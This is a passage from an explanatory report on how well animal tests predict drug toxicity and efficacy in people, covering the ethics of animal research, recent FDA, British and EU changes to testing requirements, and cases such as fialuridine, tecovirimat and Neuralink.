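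They are right that clean results are weak evidence, and this is a serious criticism because sponsors rely on clean results when they decide to go ahead. But a bad result that triples the estimated odds of harm is still useful, especially if the harm would be severe. Some combinations of species and organs also predicted harm better than the averages suggest. Tests in monkeys were good at predicting effects on the gut and nervous system, and an organ harmed in both a rodent and a larger animal was more likely to be harmed in people.

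Cancer drugs show how much predictive values depend on the drugs in the sample. *Pre-clinical animal models are poor predictors of human toxicities* (Atkins, George and colleagues, 2020) compared animal results for 108 cancer drugs, taken from investigator's brochures, with human results from published phase 1 trials. The median positive predictive value was 65% and the median negative predictive value only 50%, far below the industry's 86%. Much of that gap comes from the drugs themselves, since about 97% of them upset patients' digestion, and so an animal test that found no gut toxicity was nearly always going to be wrong. The animal tests also performed worse, since toxicity in patients was only moderately more common when the animals had shown it (about 65%) than when they hadn't (about 50%).

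Some of those mismatches may be cases where the animal test protected patients, as Atkins and colleagues acknowledge. If a drug damages dogs' kidneys, doctors check patients' kidneys closely and lower the dose early. The patients then avoid kidney damage, and the dog result counts as a false alarm in the study.

The largest comparison so far is by two Johnson & Johnson scientists, Liu and Fan (2026). *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* combined two commercial databases covering 7,565 drugs and found that specific, measurable effects carry over to people much better than vague ones. With conventional small-molecule drugs, a shortage of infection-fighting white cells in animals multiplied the odds of the same effect in people by 16, and anaemia by 10. Across all drugs, a finding labelled only "hepatotoxicity" (liver damage) multiplied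 them by 2.2. When an effect did not appear in animals, its odds in people usually hardly changed (most of the ratios were close to 1).

The high ratios may be inflated because Liu and Fan had to treat a side effect as absent if neither database recorded it. A heavily studied drug collects more reports of every kind, in animals and in people, so the two sets of reports would tend to agree even if animal tests had no predictive value. The low ratios for clean results are easier to believe because several earlier groups, including critics and industry scientists, found the same.

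### Whether the first dose is safe

The 13% chance of side effects after a clean animal result covers mild effects and every phase 1 dose, up to the highest. The chance that the first dose seriously injures someone is far lower, judging by the European Medicines Agency's count of two severe accidents in 3,100 first-in-human trials.

Animal studies contribute to that record mainly by letting the sponsor start trials at doses far below those that cause damage. Doctors also learn from them which organs to watch. A drug that harms animals only at high doses can therefore be a reasonable candidate for a trial. If a drug harms no animals at any dose, doctors have less guidance on what to watch for.

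Bailey and Balls argue that phase 1 trials are safe because they give small doses to a few closely monitored people, not because of animal testing. Nobody can settle this from the trials, since there is no comparison group of drugs given to people without animal testing. A wide margin between the dose animals tolerate and the first human dose isn't enough on its own, because monkeys had tolerated 500 times the dose of TGN1412 that nearly killed six men. For most drugs, though, the animal results, the margin and the monitoring work together and the first dose does little harm, so the hardest cases are drugs whose harm comes later.

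### Fialuridine

In the spring of 1993, doctors at the US National Institutes of Health began giving fialuridine to people with chronic hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. They planned to treat 15 patients for 24 weeks. During the first eight weeks the side effects were fairly mild, and the virus almost vanished from many patients' blood. After the ninth week the patients got worse. On 25 June one of them went into hospital with a failing liver, and the doctors stopped the trial the next day.

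The damage continued after patients stopped taking the drug, and six more became severely ill over the following weeks. Five of the seven died, and the other two survived with liver transplants. The fullest account is the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995).

Researchers had tested fialuridine in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys. The highest dose in the trial was 0.25 mg per kilogram a day. *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* (Xu, Nishimura and colleagues, 2014) reports that dogs had taken 12 times as much for 90 days, and rats 2,000 times as much for 30 days, without significant organ damage. After the disaster, rats that took a similar dose for ten weeks still had normal liver enzymes, but they had raised lactate, an acid that had built up dangerously in the patients' blood.

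The drug probably damaged mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy. Human mitochondria may take in more of the drug because of a transport protein that mouse mitochondria lack. If so, raising the dose or lengthening the study in mice would not have reliably exposed the danger.

There had been two hints. In 1992 some woodchucks, which researchers use to study hepatitis, seemed to have fat building up in their livers. A man in an earlier trial had also died of liver failure about four months after a 28-day course of the drug. The investigators discussed his death at length with the sponsor, the ethics board and the FDA, but couldn't tell whether the drug had caused it. They told the new patients in person that it might have, though the consent form did not list death as a risk. The rise in liver enzymes would normally have worried them, but such a rise is also a sign that hepatitis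 treatment is working.

The Institute of Medicine found no negligence and knew of no test available at the time that would have predicted the deaths. It also expected that some future drug would harm people in a way that animal tests had not shown.

Bailey and Balls reply that human-based tests would have caught the danger of fialuridine. The tests available now would catch it. *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*, a review of laboratory tests for liver damage, reports that human liver cells are at least 20 times as sensitive to the drug as rat cells. Xu and colleagues gave it to mice whose livers consisted mostly of human cells. At 400 mg per kilogram a day, these mice were lethargic by the third day, while ordinary mice took the same dose for two weeks without harm. At 2.5 mg per kilogram a day, ten times the highest human dose, the mice with human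 liver cells had signs of liver damage in their blood after two weeks. Sofosbuvir, a related drug that is safe for the human liver, did not cause these signs.

That is encouraging but weak evidence that the test works. The researchers already knew which drug was dangerous, and two drugs, one harmful and one harmless, are too few to estimate sensitivity or specificity. The Institute of Medicine was also judging what the investigators could have done in 1993, when they did not have these mice.

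### The claim that 90% of drugs fail after passing animal tests

In a 2026 press release, the FDA repeated the best-known statistic about animal testing, that "more than 90 percent" of drugs that clear animal studies never win approval. Its 2025 roadmap for reducing animal tests cites the figure as evidence that animals are poor models of human disease. The figure is about right, since roughly one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market, but it is nearly useless for measuring how well animal tests detect toxic drugs.

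Drugs fail in clinical trials more often from lack of efficacy than from toxicity. *Preclinical species gene expression database* attributes about 57% of failures to lack of efficacy, and 35% in phase 1 and 28% from phase 2 onwards to safety. In *Six decades of evidence*, Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026) defend their finding that about 77% of clinical failures have biological causes, but that figure combines toxicity, lack of efficacy and problems with how the body handles the drug. They also say they did not measure the accuracy of animal tests.

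The drugs that animal tests stopped are missing too. Suppose companies have 1,000 candidates, of which 300 would prove too toxic for people. Of the other 700, 12% would go on to win approval, and the rest would fail for other reasons. The figures are invented, but they show how little the failure rate depends on the safety test:

| Animal safety test | Enter human trials | Win approval | Fail in trials |
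|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 84 | 92% |
| Stops 200 of the toxic drugs and 100 of the others | 700 | 72 | 90% |
| Perfect | 700 | 84 | 88% |

Even with a perfect safety test, 88% of drugs would still fail, compared with 92% with no test at all. Judging how good the animal tests are therefore requires comparing animal and human results for each drug, as Monticello and colleagues did.

### What false alarms cost

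The imperfect test in that example stops 100 drugs that people would have tolerated, 12 of which would have won approval. These are false refusals, although the sponsor usually makes the decision and no regulator hears of it. The test also keeps 200 toxic drugs out of human trials. If those drugs would only have made a few volunteers sick for a day, losing 12 useful medicines is by far the greater harm. The test is easier to justify if they would have acted like fialuridine, because investigators have a duty to the people they experiment on. The loss is smaller if the company has a similar molecule ready, since patients then get a medicine late instead of not at all.

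Nobody knows how often animal tests raise false alarms. Companies discard many molecules during screening, according to *Current nonclinical testing paradigms in support of safe clinical trials* (2017), an industry paper, and they don't test those molecules in people to find out whether the alarms were right. The 128 false alarms in the rebuilt table come from drugs that went on to human testing anyway, probably because the damage in animals was mild, reversible or confined to high doses. The alarms that ended a drug's development would have been more serious, and may have been right more often.

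The usual example of a false alarm is aspirin, which might never have passed animal tests, according to the FDA's roadmap. The example is hypothetical and doesn't show how often false alarms happen.

Animal cancer tests can be partly checked against human experience, because companies typically finish them late, when many people have already taken the drug. *Animal to human translation* (Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues, 2019), a review of reviews on the subject, includes an analysis of 287 approved drugs that researchers had tested in rats and mice to see whether they cause cancer. The results agreed with human experience for 146 of them, or 51%. But a small increase in the risk of a common cancer is hard to detect in people, so some drugs that appear to cause cancer only in animals may also cause it in people.

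Rules about human data can also create false alarms. After the fialuridine deaths, an FDA task force wanted investigators to assume that every adverse event in a trial came from the drug. The Institute of Medicine strongly disagreed and was sceptical of proposals for much more safety reporting. It warned that companies might abandon drugs that further testing would have shown to be safe and effective.

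### Whether a treatment that works in animals works in people

The high failure rate is more relevant to efficacy, since most drugs that enter trials had looked useful in animals and the most common reason they fail is lack of efficacy. But a bad animal model is only one possible explanation. The sponsor may have chosen the wrong dose, the wrong patients or a trial too small to detect the benefit. Filipova and colleagues cite AstraZeneca, whose success rate rose from 4% to 19% after it changed how it chose targets, doses and patients. The company also used more human tissue, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from relying less on animals.

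*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) used 122 systematic reviews to follow 367 treatments for 54 diseases from the animal stage onward. Among the 281 treatments first tested in animals more than ten years earlier, 50% had reached some kind of human study, 40% a randomised trial and 5% approval. The approval rate ranged from 0% for mental health disorders (16 treatments) to 20% for cancer (15 treatments). It was 1% for diseases of the heart and circulation, including stroke.

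The 5% figure has the same weakness as the 90% figure. *The 5% Problem*, a 2026 review that favors non-animal methods, warns that a treatment can miss approval because nobody would pay for its development or because the trial was badly designed. The treatments also didn't all move from animals to people, since for 49 of them the first animal study came after the first human one.

*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review of 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for acute injuries, shows how much the definition of success matters. Of 83 drugs with a known outcome, regulators had approved three as new drugs for the injury studied, another four with qualifications, and a further 29 for something else. Statins are in the last group, and their failure to become an injury treatment has little to do with whether they are safe or useful medicines.

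Ineichen and colleagues also report an 86% "concordance" between positive results in animals and in people. For each of 62 treatments, they took the ratio of the share of clinical studies with positive results to the share of animal studies with positive results, then averaged the ratios. Suppose one treatment did twice as well in people as in animals, and another half as well. The average ratio would be 1, or perfect concordance, even though the animal results were misleading for both. The 86% is therefore not the share of treatments for which animal tests were right. The simpler counts are more informative. Results were positive in 79% of animal studies, 62% of clinical studies and 50% of randomised trials, so positive results became less common as the tests became stricter.

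Part of that decline comes from how researchers do the animal studies. A review that Ineichen and colleagues cite found that in studies of cardiac arrest, animals received the drug after about 9.5 minutes and people after about 19.4. Another review found that a cancer-killing virus shrank 80 to 100% of tumours in animals but at most 24% in people, and that effects were smaller in more careful studies.

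Selective reporting makes the evidence look better still. For *Preclinical efficacy studies in investigator brochures* (2018), Wieschowski and colleagues read 109 brochures for phase 1 and 2 trials that three German ethics boards had approved. The brochures described 708 studies of whether the drug worked. Fewer than 5% of the descriptions mentioned basic safeguards such as random assignment, blinding or a calculation of how many animals the study needed, and 89% cited no published report that a board could check. Only 6% of the studies had found no effect, and in 82% of the brochures every study was positive.

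Results this positive are implausible. The average brochure contained six or seven studies. Even if every drug worked and each study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a brochure with six studies would be entirely positive only about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ = 26%). Sponsors must be leaving out many failed experiments or running mainly experiments that are bound to succeed. Since nearly three-quarters of the US board chairs in the survey by Baugh and colleagues relied heavily on the brochure, a board could ask the sponsor for a list of every efficacy study it started, including those that found nothing.

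### Tests on human cells

New approach methods, the tests meant to replace or reduce animal studies, include human cells on chips and computer models. They avoid the differences between species, but they can fail too, as the first tests of TGN1412 on human blood cells did. The fair way to judge them is by the same measures used to show the weakness of animal tests.

*Human Tissue in the Evaluation of Safety and Efficacy of New Medicines* describes a study of drugs that are toxic to the human liver. Rodents showed liver damage from 60% of more than 800 such drugs in one set of records, and from 49% of about 130 in another. A 2026 review, *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, puts the agreement between animals and people at 50 to 60%.

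A liver chip is a small device in which human liver cells grow in channels fed by flowing liquid. In 2022 Ewart and colleagues, many of them from Emulate, which makes the chip, published a test of 27 drugs on 870 chips. The chips flagged 87% of the drugs that harm the human liver and none of the harmless ones.

The precision of the sensitivity and specificity estimates depends mainly on the number of drugs tested, not the number of chips. Even if 13 of the 27 drugs had been harmless, clearing all 13 would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 23% (3 ÷ 13). A set this small also can't rule out a sensitivity of about 60%.

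| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | A worrying result multiplies the odds by | A clean result divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, all organs (Monticello and colleagues) | 48% | 84% | 3 | 1.6 |
| Liver chip, as measured | 87% | 100% | No limit | 7.7 |
| Liver chip, pessimistic reading | 60% | 77% | 2.6 | 1.9 |

If the measured figures hold up, a chip test that finds no toxicity would reassure a board far more than an animal test that finds none. On the pessimistic reading, the chip is about as good as the animals. Settling this would require a trial with many more drugs, chosen without looking at the animal results. The 2022 set included toxic drugs that had passed animal tests, and the animal tests had by definition missed all of those.

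Chips would need to cover much more than the liver. Fialuridine also injured patients' nerves, muscles and pancreas, and one organ can turn a drug into a substance that harms another. *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* (Craven, 2026) describes a 2026 paper in which Lei and colleagues report that few validated methods exist for detecting harm to reproduction and the developing fetus, cancer from long-term use, or slow damage to organs. The first AI-based drug development tool that the FDA has qualified, listed in its progress report, helps pathologists score liver biopsies from trial patients, so it does not fill those gaps.

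Thalidomide's harm would fall into one of them. Rats and mice are largely resistant to the limb defects that the drug causes in rabbits, monkeys and people, so a sponsor that tested it only in rodents could have missed them.

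## Whether animal tests should be required

A bad result in animals roughly triples the estimated odds that a drug will harm people, and a clean result lowers them only a little. A regulator that stops requiring the tests therefore loses some information, and has to decide whether that information justifies the harm the tests do. Without the tests, volunteers in first-in-human trials may be harmed by a danger that animals would have shown. But the tests can harm future patients by delaying a good drug or wrongly stopping it. The animals gain nothing from the drug, and toxicologists usually kill them after the tests to examine their organs.

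### What the research codes require

In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted 16 people, most of them doctors, of crimes that included lethal experiments on prisoners. Their judgment listed ten conditions for experiments on people, which are now called the Nuremberg Code. One condition is that researchers must base an experiment on "the results of animal experimentation" and on knowledge of the disease, so that the expected results justify it.

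The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' organisations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. Under the first version, research on people was to be based on "laboratory and animal experiments or other scientifically established facts". In 1975 the Association removed the option of relying on other established facts and told researchers to respect the welfare of the animals they use. In 2000 it added that animal experiments were needed only where appropriate. The 2024 revision keeps that qualification and the sentence on welfare, and adds that trials must be rigorously designed and avoid wasteful research.

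Both codes protect the people in the experiment, and the animal clause is there because researchers shouldn't injure a person to learn something they could have learned beforehand. In 1947 that meant testing on animals, because methods such as growing human liver cells on a chip didn't exist. The same reasoning doesn't support an animal test when another test gives better evidence, or when no animal reacts to the drug as people do. So the codes give a strong ethical basis for requiring evidence of safety before a first-in-human trial, but a much weaker one for requiring that the evidence come from animals.

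### Whether people may use animals this way

The codes assume that people may experiment on animals to benefit other people. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer challenged this in *Animal Liberation* (1975). His principle of equal consideration of interests holds that a given amount of pain matters as much in a monkey as in a person. Under this principle, lives can still differ in value, because a being that makes plans for the future may lose more by dying. Singer asks experimenters whether they would perform the same experiment on a human orphan with severe brain damage who is no more aware than the animal. If they wouldn't, he thinks they are favoring their own species without a reason.

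Singer judges actions by their consequences, so he can accept some experiments. In a 2006 BBC documentary, the neurosurgeon Tipu Aziz told him that research on about 100 monkeys had helped some 40,000 people with Parkinson's disease. Singer agreed that such research could be justified.

The American philosopher Tom Regan rejected this weighing. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he argued that any creature with beliefs, desires and a life that can go well or badly for it has a right not to be used merely as a means to someone else's good. Applying this to drug testing, he wrote that people may accept a risk for themselves but may not transfer it to someone who hasn't chosen it. On this view, it is wrong for a company to test a drug on a monkey to protect a human volunteer, though the volunteer may take the untested drug.

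Regan's critics point to his own example of an overcrowded lifeboat with four people and a dog on board, which seems to support medical research on animals. He thought the people should throw the dog overboard, because death is a smaller loss to a dog than to a person, and that they should do the same even if it meant sacrificing a million dogs. Regan replied that the dog in the lifeboat was already in danger, whereas a laboratory animal is in danger only because somebody put it there.

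The American philosopher Carl Cohen defended animal research in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 1986. He argued that rights exist only among beings who can make moral claims on one another, so animals have none, though people still have a duty not to make them suffer needlessly. One objection is that babies can't make moral claims either. Cohen replied that rights belong to humans as a kind of being, whatever a particular human can do. Singer's orphan example challenges that claim.

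These positions lead to different answers about the same test. The FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, published in April 2025, says that developing an antibody typically takes 144 monkeys and other primates. Suppose those studies prevented one accident like the London one in every 100 programmes, a rate invented here for illustration. Saving six people from a life-threatening reaction would then take 14,400 primates, or 2,400 for each person. Cohen would probably accept the trade, and Regan would reject it even for one monkey. Singer would want to know how much the monkeys suffered and whether another test could have done the job. Evidence on the accuracy of animal tests therefore matters a great deal to Singer and Cohen but not at all to Regan.

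### The three Rs and the European harm-benefit test

Most governments allow people to harm animals for medical research when the harm is necessary and as small as possible. The usual way to apply this comes from *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique* (1959), by the British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch, and people call it the three Rs:

- **Replacement:** use a method without animals where one will do.
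- **Reduction:** use fewer animals to get the same information.
- **Refinement:** change the procedure so that the animals suffer less.

Researchers can reduce the number of animals in a study only so far, because a study with too few may show nothing and waste all of them. Common flaws in animal studies of whether drugs work, such as failing to assign animals at random, also waste animals.

European Union law makes the three Rs compulsory. Under a 2010 directive that protects vertebrates and animals such as octopuses, an authority must approve each project before it starts. The authority classifies the procedures by severity and decides whether the expected benefit to people, animals or the environment justifies the suffering. Researchers may not use a live animal if EU legislation recognises another way to get the result.

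This harm-benefit assessment is less independent for safety tests than for basic research. When a medicines regulator demands a monkey study, the authority assessing it can hardly decide that the study has no benefit, because the sponsor can't run the trial without it. The authority can ask for fewer monkeys or better pain relief, but the regulator mostly decides whether the monkeys are needed when it sets the requirements for the trial.

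American law requires less. The Animal Welfare Act covers monkeys, dogs and pigs, but not rats and mice bred for research. Researchers must consider alternatives to painful procedures, and a committee at their institution reviews their plans, but the Act does not require anyone to weigh the harm against the benefit.

### Why the same change appeals to two camps

When the FDA announced its roadmap, Marty Makary, then commissioner, called it "a win-win for public health and ethics". He promised faster treatments and lower costs, and said thousands of animals a year, including dogs and primates, could eventually be spared.

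People who want drugs sooner dislike animal tests because they take time, cost money and sometimes stop drugs that patients would have tolerated. A single primate can cost up to $50,000, according to the FDA. People who want to spare animals also object, and for some tests both groups are clearly right. The FDA's progress report *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) describes studies of whether a drug causes cancer, which use more than 1,000 animals for each product. These studies agree with human experience only about half the time. Most come after the first human trials, so a sponsor can usually replace one with a careful review of existing evidence without adding to those volunteers' risk.

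People who want to spare animals and people who mainly want speed disagree when using fewer animals takes longer. Testing one dose at a time, and using each result to choose the next, requires fewer animals than testing five doses at once but takes more time. Those who mainly want speed may be willing to use more animals to get an answer sooner.

Neither side is mainly concerned with the volunteers, and whether they face more risk depends on what replaces the animal test. Suppose 100 new antibodies are about to enter human trials, and four of them would seriously injure volunteers at the planned doses. Monkey studies catch two of the four, and a test on human blood cells catches three. For a company that had run only monkey studies, switching to the blood cells would reduce the number of dangerous antibodies that get through from two to one. But since the London accident many companies have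 run both tests. If the monkeys catch the antibody that the blood cells miss, dropping them raises the number that get through from none to one. To avoid adding risk for volunteers, the new test must catch the same dangers as the animal test, and counting how many it catches isn't enough to establish that.

Tests on blood cells are a good way to look for a surge of cytokines like the one in London, but they can't show a fall in blood pressure, a seizure or a slow build-up of the drug. A sponsor that skips the animal study can partly make up for it by starting at a lower dose and leaving longer gaps between volunteers, though this reduces the time saved. It should also tell the volunteers that it skipped the study. Consent forms normally list the organs that the drug damaged in animals, and without that information volunteers would be accepting a danger that nobody has looked for.

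### What the United States has changed

| Date | Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | FDA Modernization Act 2.0 | Replaces animal tests with "nonclinical tests" in the law on starting human trials | Law |
| April 2025 | FDA roadmap | Aims to make animal safety studies the exception within three to five years | Plan |
| December 2025 | Guidance on antibodies | Advises against most long primate studies, and in some cases against any animal toxicity study | Draft, not binding |
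| March 2026 | Guidance on new approach methods | Describes how a sponsor can show that a new method is reliable | Draft, not binding |
| May 2026 | Guidance on cancer drugs | Streamlines animal safety studies for some cancer drugs | Draft, not binding |
| September 2026 | FDA rule on wording | Brings the FDA's regulations into line with the 2022 law | In force in February 2027 at the earliest |
| December 2025 and July 2026 | FDA Modernization Act 3.0 | Orders the FDA to make that change of wording | Passed by each chamber, not yet law |

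None of these measures bans animal tests, and a sponsor must still submit safety data before giving a drug to people.

Before 2022 the law referred to "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)". The new term also covers tests that use no animals. According to the roadmap, the Act also removed a requirement for animal studies of biosimilars, which are near copies of approved biological drugs. The statute no longer makes animal testing compulsory, as supporters often say, but the FDA can still put a trial on hold if it has too little information to assess the risks, and for most new drugs that information still comes from animals.

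The roadmap begins with antibodies, which often work only in people and other primates. The FDA planned to extend the approach to other biological drugs and later to conventional ones. It said it would waive animal studies in a few pilot cases and follow the trials closely. It would also count the harms that doctors first discovered in people, and might run a randomised comparison of three and six months of animal testing, with and without artificial intelligence.

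The randomised comparison would be especially useful because it could show what the longer studies add. Pilot cases can reveal that a new method is badly wrong, but not that it is as safe as the old system. If the FDA waived animal tests for 100 drugs and nobody was hurt, the true rate of severe accidents could still be as high as 3%, more than 40 times the rate of about 0.06% recorded in Europe.

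*Monoclonal Antibodies* (2025), the FDA's December draft, contains the most detailed change. It covers antibodies with a single target, except in cancer. The FDA reasons that because these large molecules rarely attach to anything else, they mostly cause harm by doing too much of what they are meant to do. Scientists can therefore predict many of the dangers from what the target does in the body. Sponsors generally don't need primate studies longer than three months if they combine the three-month results with everything else they know. They need no animal toxicity study if the antibody has no effect in any animal species, or if results from similar antibodies show that animals haven't predicted the harm to people.

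Shortening animal studies makes little difference to the first volunteers. International guidelines generally require an animal study to last about as long as the human trial it supports, up to a maximum, so a six-month primate study mainly protects patients in later, longer trials. Dropping all animal toxicity studies does affect the first dose. But if an antibody does nothing in any animal, an animal study would produce a clean result whether or not the drug was dangerous to people. In that case, basing the first dose on tests in human cells is better for volunteers than relying on a misleading result from monkeys.

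The FDA also asks sponsors to consider whether they can study a safety concern in human trials instead of in animals. This is reasonable when doctors can detect the problem early and reverse it, as with a modest fall in blood cells, but much harder to defend when the damage develops unnoticed, as it did with fialuridine.

Under the March draft, a sponsor that uses a new method must define the question the method will answer and show that it is relevant to human biology, that its results are reliable and repeatable, and that they will help the regulator decide. The FDA includes computer simulations among these methods, along with tests on "phylogenetically lower" animals such as zebrafish and worms, so some tests that count as alternatives to animal testing still use animals. Someone who follows Singer would ask whether a zebrafish can feel pain, not how closely it is related to people.

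In *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026), the campaign group Rise for Animals complains of a double standard, because new methods have to pass validation that animal tests never had to pass. The group is right about the history. But first-in-human trials have been fairly safe under a system that included animal tests, and nobody has a comparable record for a system without them. The fair remedy is to hold animal tests to the same standard and drop the ones that fail it.

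The May draft covers certain biological cancer drugs and conjugated products, such as antibodies that carry a toxic drug to a tumour. According to PRIA's *FDA Draft Aims to Slash Animal Tests for New Cancer Drugs*, it mainly concerns three-month toxicity studies. The case for cutting tests is better for these drugs because patients with advanced cancer have more to lose from waiting than healthy volunteers do. Another draft, which the FDA lists among its measures to speed up early trials, concerns computer models for estimating the MABEL. These models could directly protect the first volunteers, because the London dose was wrong for a reason that tests on monkeys couldn't reveal.

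The FDA (2026) issued the wording rule on 21 September, replacing "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations without changing the standard of evidence. The public can comment until 7 December 2026, and the rule can take effect on 4 February 2027 at the earliest, according to Rise for Animals. If the FDA receives significant objections, it will withdraw the rule and use the slower ordinary procedure.

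The FDA Modernization Act 3.0 would require much the same thing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026) lists 21 provisions that the FDA would have to amend within a year, with the new wording taking effect on publication. Buntz (2025), in *Senate clears FDA Modernization Act 3.0*, reports that the Senate passed its own bill by unanimous consent on 16 December 2025. The House passed its version on 20 July 2026. One chamber still has to pass the other's bill before the president can sign it. At the end of September the House bill was waiting in the Senate, and no enactment had been reported by early December.

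A law would be harder to reverse than a rule, which matters because the agency's leadership keeps changing. Makary resigned in May 2026. His acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, who issued the September rule, resigned effective 4 December. Sara Brenner will replace him, according to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026).

Companies may keep testing on animals even if the FDA stops asking them to, because a company that wants to sell a drug worldwide needs evidence that satisfies every regulator. The Capitol Forum's *FDA's Plan to Reduce Drug Testing on Animals May Take Longer* quotes scientists and lawyers who doubt that the industry can change in three to five years. The National Association for Biomedical Research, which represents institutions that use animals, says that no full replacement for animal testing exists.

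### The British and European plans

In November 2025 the British government published a strategy for replacing animals in science. The government aims to end regulatory skin and eye irritation tests on animals by the end of 2026, and mouse tests of the strength of botulinum toxin (Botox) in 2027. By 2030 it aims to cut certain studies in dogs and primates, which track how a medicine moves through the body, by at least 35%.

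Only the last of these targets has much to do with first-in-human trials. Irritation tests mostly concern chemicals, and the mouse test checks batches of a product that doctors already use. Studies of how a drug moves through the body help researchers choose the first dose, so replacing them with a poor alternative could put volunteers at risk. That may be why the government set a partial target for these studies and gave it a later date.

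The European Union has stronger law on animal testing but a looser timetable for ending it. In 2023, after more than 1.2 million people signed a petition, the European Commission promised a roadmap towards ending animal tests in chemical safety assessment, including for medicines. It declined to propose a law that would end animal experiments by a fixed date. That year it also proposed a medicines law that would forbid sponsors to test on animals where a satisfactory alternative exists.

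An American sponsor may use an alternative to an animal test if it can persuade the FDA to accept it, whereas a European sponsor must use the alternative once EU legislation recognises it. The European approach protects animals better after recognition, but it also makes mistakes more serious. If the EU recognised an unreliable test, no sponsor could run the animal study that could expose the problem. This is a good reason for the EU to be slow to recognise a test, although some animals will die because of the delay.

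### When animals provide the only evidence of benefit

In 2002 the FDA adopted the Animal Rule, which lets companies use animal studies to show that a drug works. It applies to drugs against lethal or disabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agents, when researchers can't ethically expose people to the agent and field trials aren't feasible. Companies must still test the drug's safety in people.

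The FDA sets four conditions for the evidence that the drug works:

1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the agent causes harm and how the drug prevents it.
2. The drug works in more than one species whose response should predict the human one, unless a single species is an especially good model.
3. The studies measure something that matters to patients, usually survival.
4. Data from animals and people allow researchers to choose an effective human dose.

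The smallpox drug tecovirimat is a good test of the rule. The smallpox virus now exists only in two secure laboratories, so there are no patients, and nobody could justify infecting volunteers with a virus that killed about three in ten of the people it infected. Researchers instead infected monkeys and rabbits with related viruses, and more than 90% of the animals treated at suitable doses survived. A safety trial in 359 healthy people found mostly mild side effects, and the FDA approved the drug in 2018.

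Most treatments that work in animals fail in people, but the case for approving tecovirimat on animal evidence was stronger than usual for two reasons. The drug attacks a protein in the virus, so differences between monkeys and people matter less than they do for a drug that acts on the patient's own cells. Wrongly refusing it would also have been far worse than wrongly approving it, because the drug is fairly safe and an outbreak would leave no time for a trial.

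When mpox, a milder disease caused by a related virus, spread around the world in 2022, many doctors treated it with tecovirimat. In a trial of 597 patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the drug did not heal the rash faster than a placebo did, and an international trial had the same result. This doesn't prove that the drug would fail against smallpox. In the animal tests, researchers gave it within days of infection and measured survival, while the mpox patients already had a rash and very few of them died. But the trials are the best human evidence so far, and they should lower confidence in the drug.

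The approval still looks right, because a government facing smallpox would have few alternatives. The same evidence would be a poor reason to approve a drug for Alzheimer's disease, where trials in people are possible. The rule is also hardest on the animals, since the untreated ones have to die for the comparison to work. A defender of Regan's view would have to say that governments should face smallpox without the drug, while Singer's approach could allow the experiments because they need few animals and an outbreak could kill many people.

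### Neuralink

Neuralink makes a brain implant that lets paralysed people control a computer by thought. A robot inserts the implant's fine electrode threads into the brain. The company tested the device in pigs, sheep and monkeys.

In December 2022 Reuters reported that current and former Neuralink employees blamed pressure from Musk for rushed and botched experiments. Reuters estimated that the company had killed about 1,500 animals since 2018, including more than 280 sheep, pigs and monkeys. The total doesn't show wrongdoing, since researchers routinely kill animals to examine them. The errors are more worrying. In 2021 staff implanted devices of the wrong size in 25 of 60 pigs, a mistake that employees thought better preparation would have prevented. They said such errors weakened the evidence and led the company to repeat experiments, killing more animals.

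Official findings were milder. In July 2023 the US Department of Agriculture, which enforces the Animal Welfare Act, said its inspectors had found only one breach, a surgeon's use of an unapproved sealant on a monkey in 2019, which the company had reported itself. The finding doesn't contradict the employees, because the Act doesn't forbid badly planned experiments. Reuters later reported that the FDA had inspected the company's animal laboratories in June 2023 and found gaps in quality control, including missing calibration records and undocumented departures from the study plan. Such gaps weaken the evidence, because a reviewer can't confirm that an instrument was accurate without its calibration records.

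The FDA refused Neuralink's first request for a human trial in early 2022, according to employees who spoke to Reuters. Its reported concerns included the lithium battery, the risk that threads would move within the brain, and whether surgeons could remove the device without damaging tissue. The company announced in May 2023 that it had permission, weeks before the agency inspected its laboratories.

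In January 2024 surgeons implanted Neuralink's device in Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders. Within weeks many of its threads had pulled out of his brain, and he lost some control of the cursor until engineers changed the software. Reuters reported that Neuralink had seen threads retract in animals but had thought the risk too low to justify a redesign. The company therefore had enough evidence from animal tests to tell Arbaugh about the danger and try to fix it before the surgery.

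## What review costs in time, and attempts to shorten it

Neuralink waited more than a year after the FDA first refused its trial before getting permission to start, but the agency had named specific dangers for the company to address. Other sponsors lose months in which nobody learns anything, for example while dozens of hospitals separately review the same protocol. Savulescu and Pinker argued that pointless delays kill people, but neither measured how many. In 2011, Simon Whitney, an American doctor and lawyer, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, proposed a way to measure these deaths.

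### Counting the deaths from a slow trial

Whitney and Schneider multiply four numbers:

deaths = eligible patients per month × deaths prevented per patient treated × months of delay × rise in the share of patients treated

They applied this to ISIS-2, the heart attack trial that Savulescu thought had gone on too long.

1. **Patients.** American hospitals admitted 760,000 people with heart attacks in 1987, and about 31% of such patients were suitable for a clot-dissolving drug. That is 19,633 people a month.
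2. **Benefit.** The best treatment in the trial, streptokinase plus aspirin, prevented about 5.6 deaths for every 100 patients.
3. **Delay.** American hospitals enrolled 12 patients a month, and British hospitals enrolled 177. If the Americans had matched the British, the trial would have finished eight months sooner.
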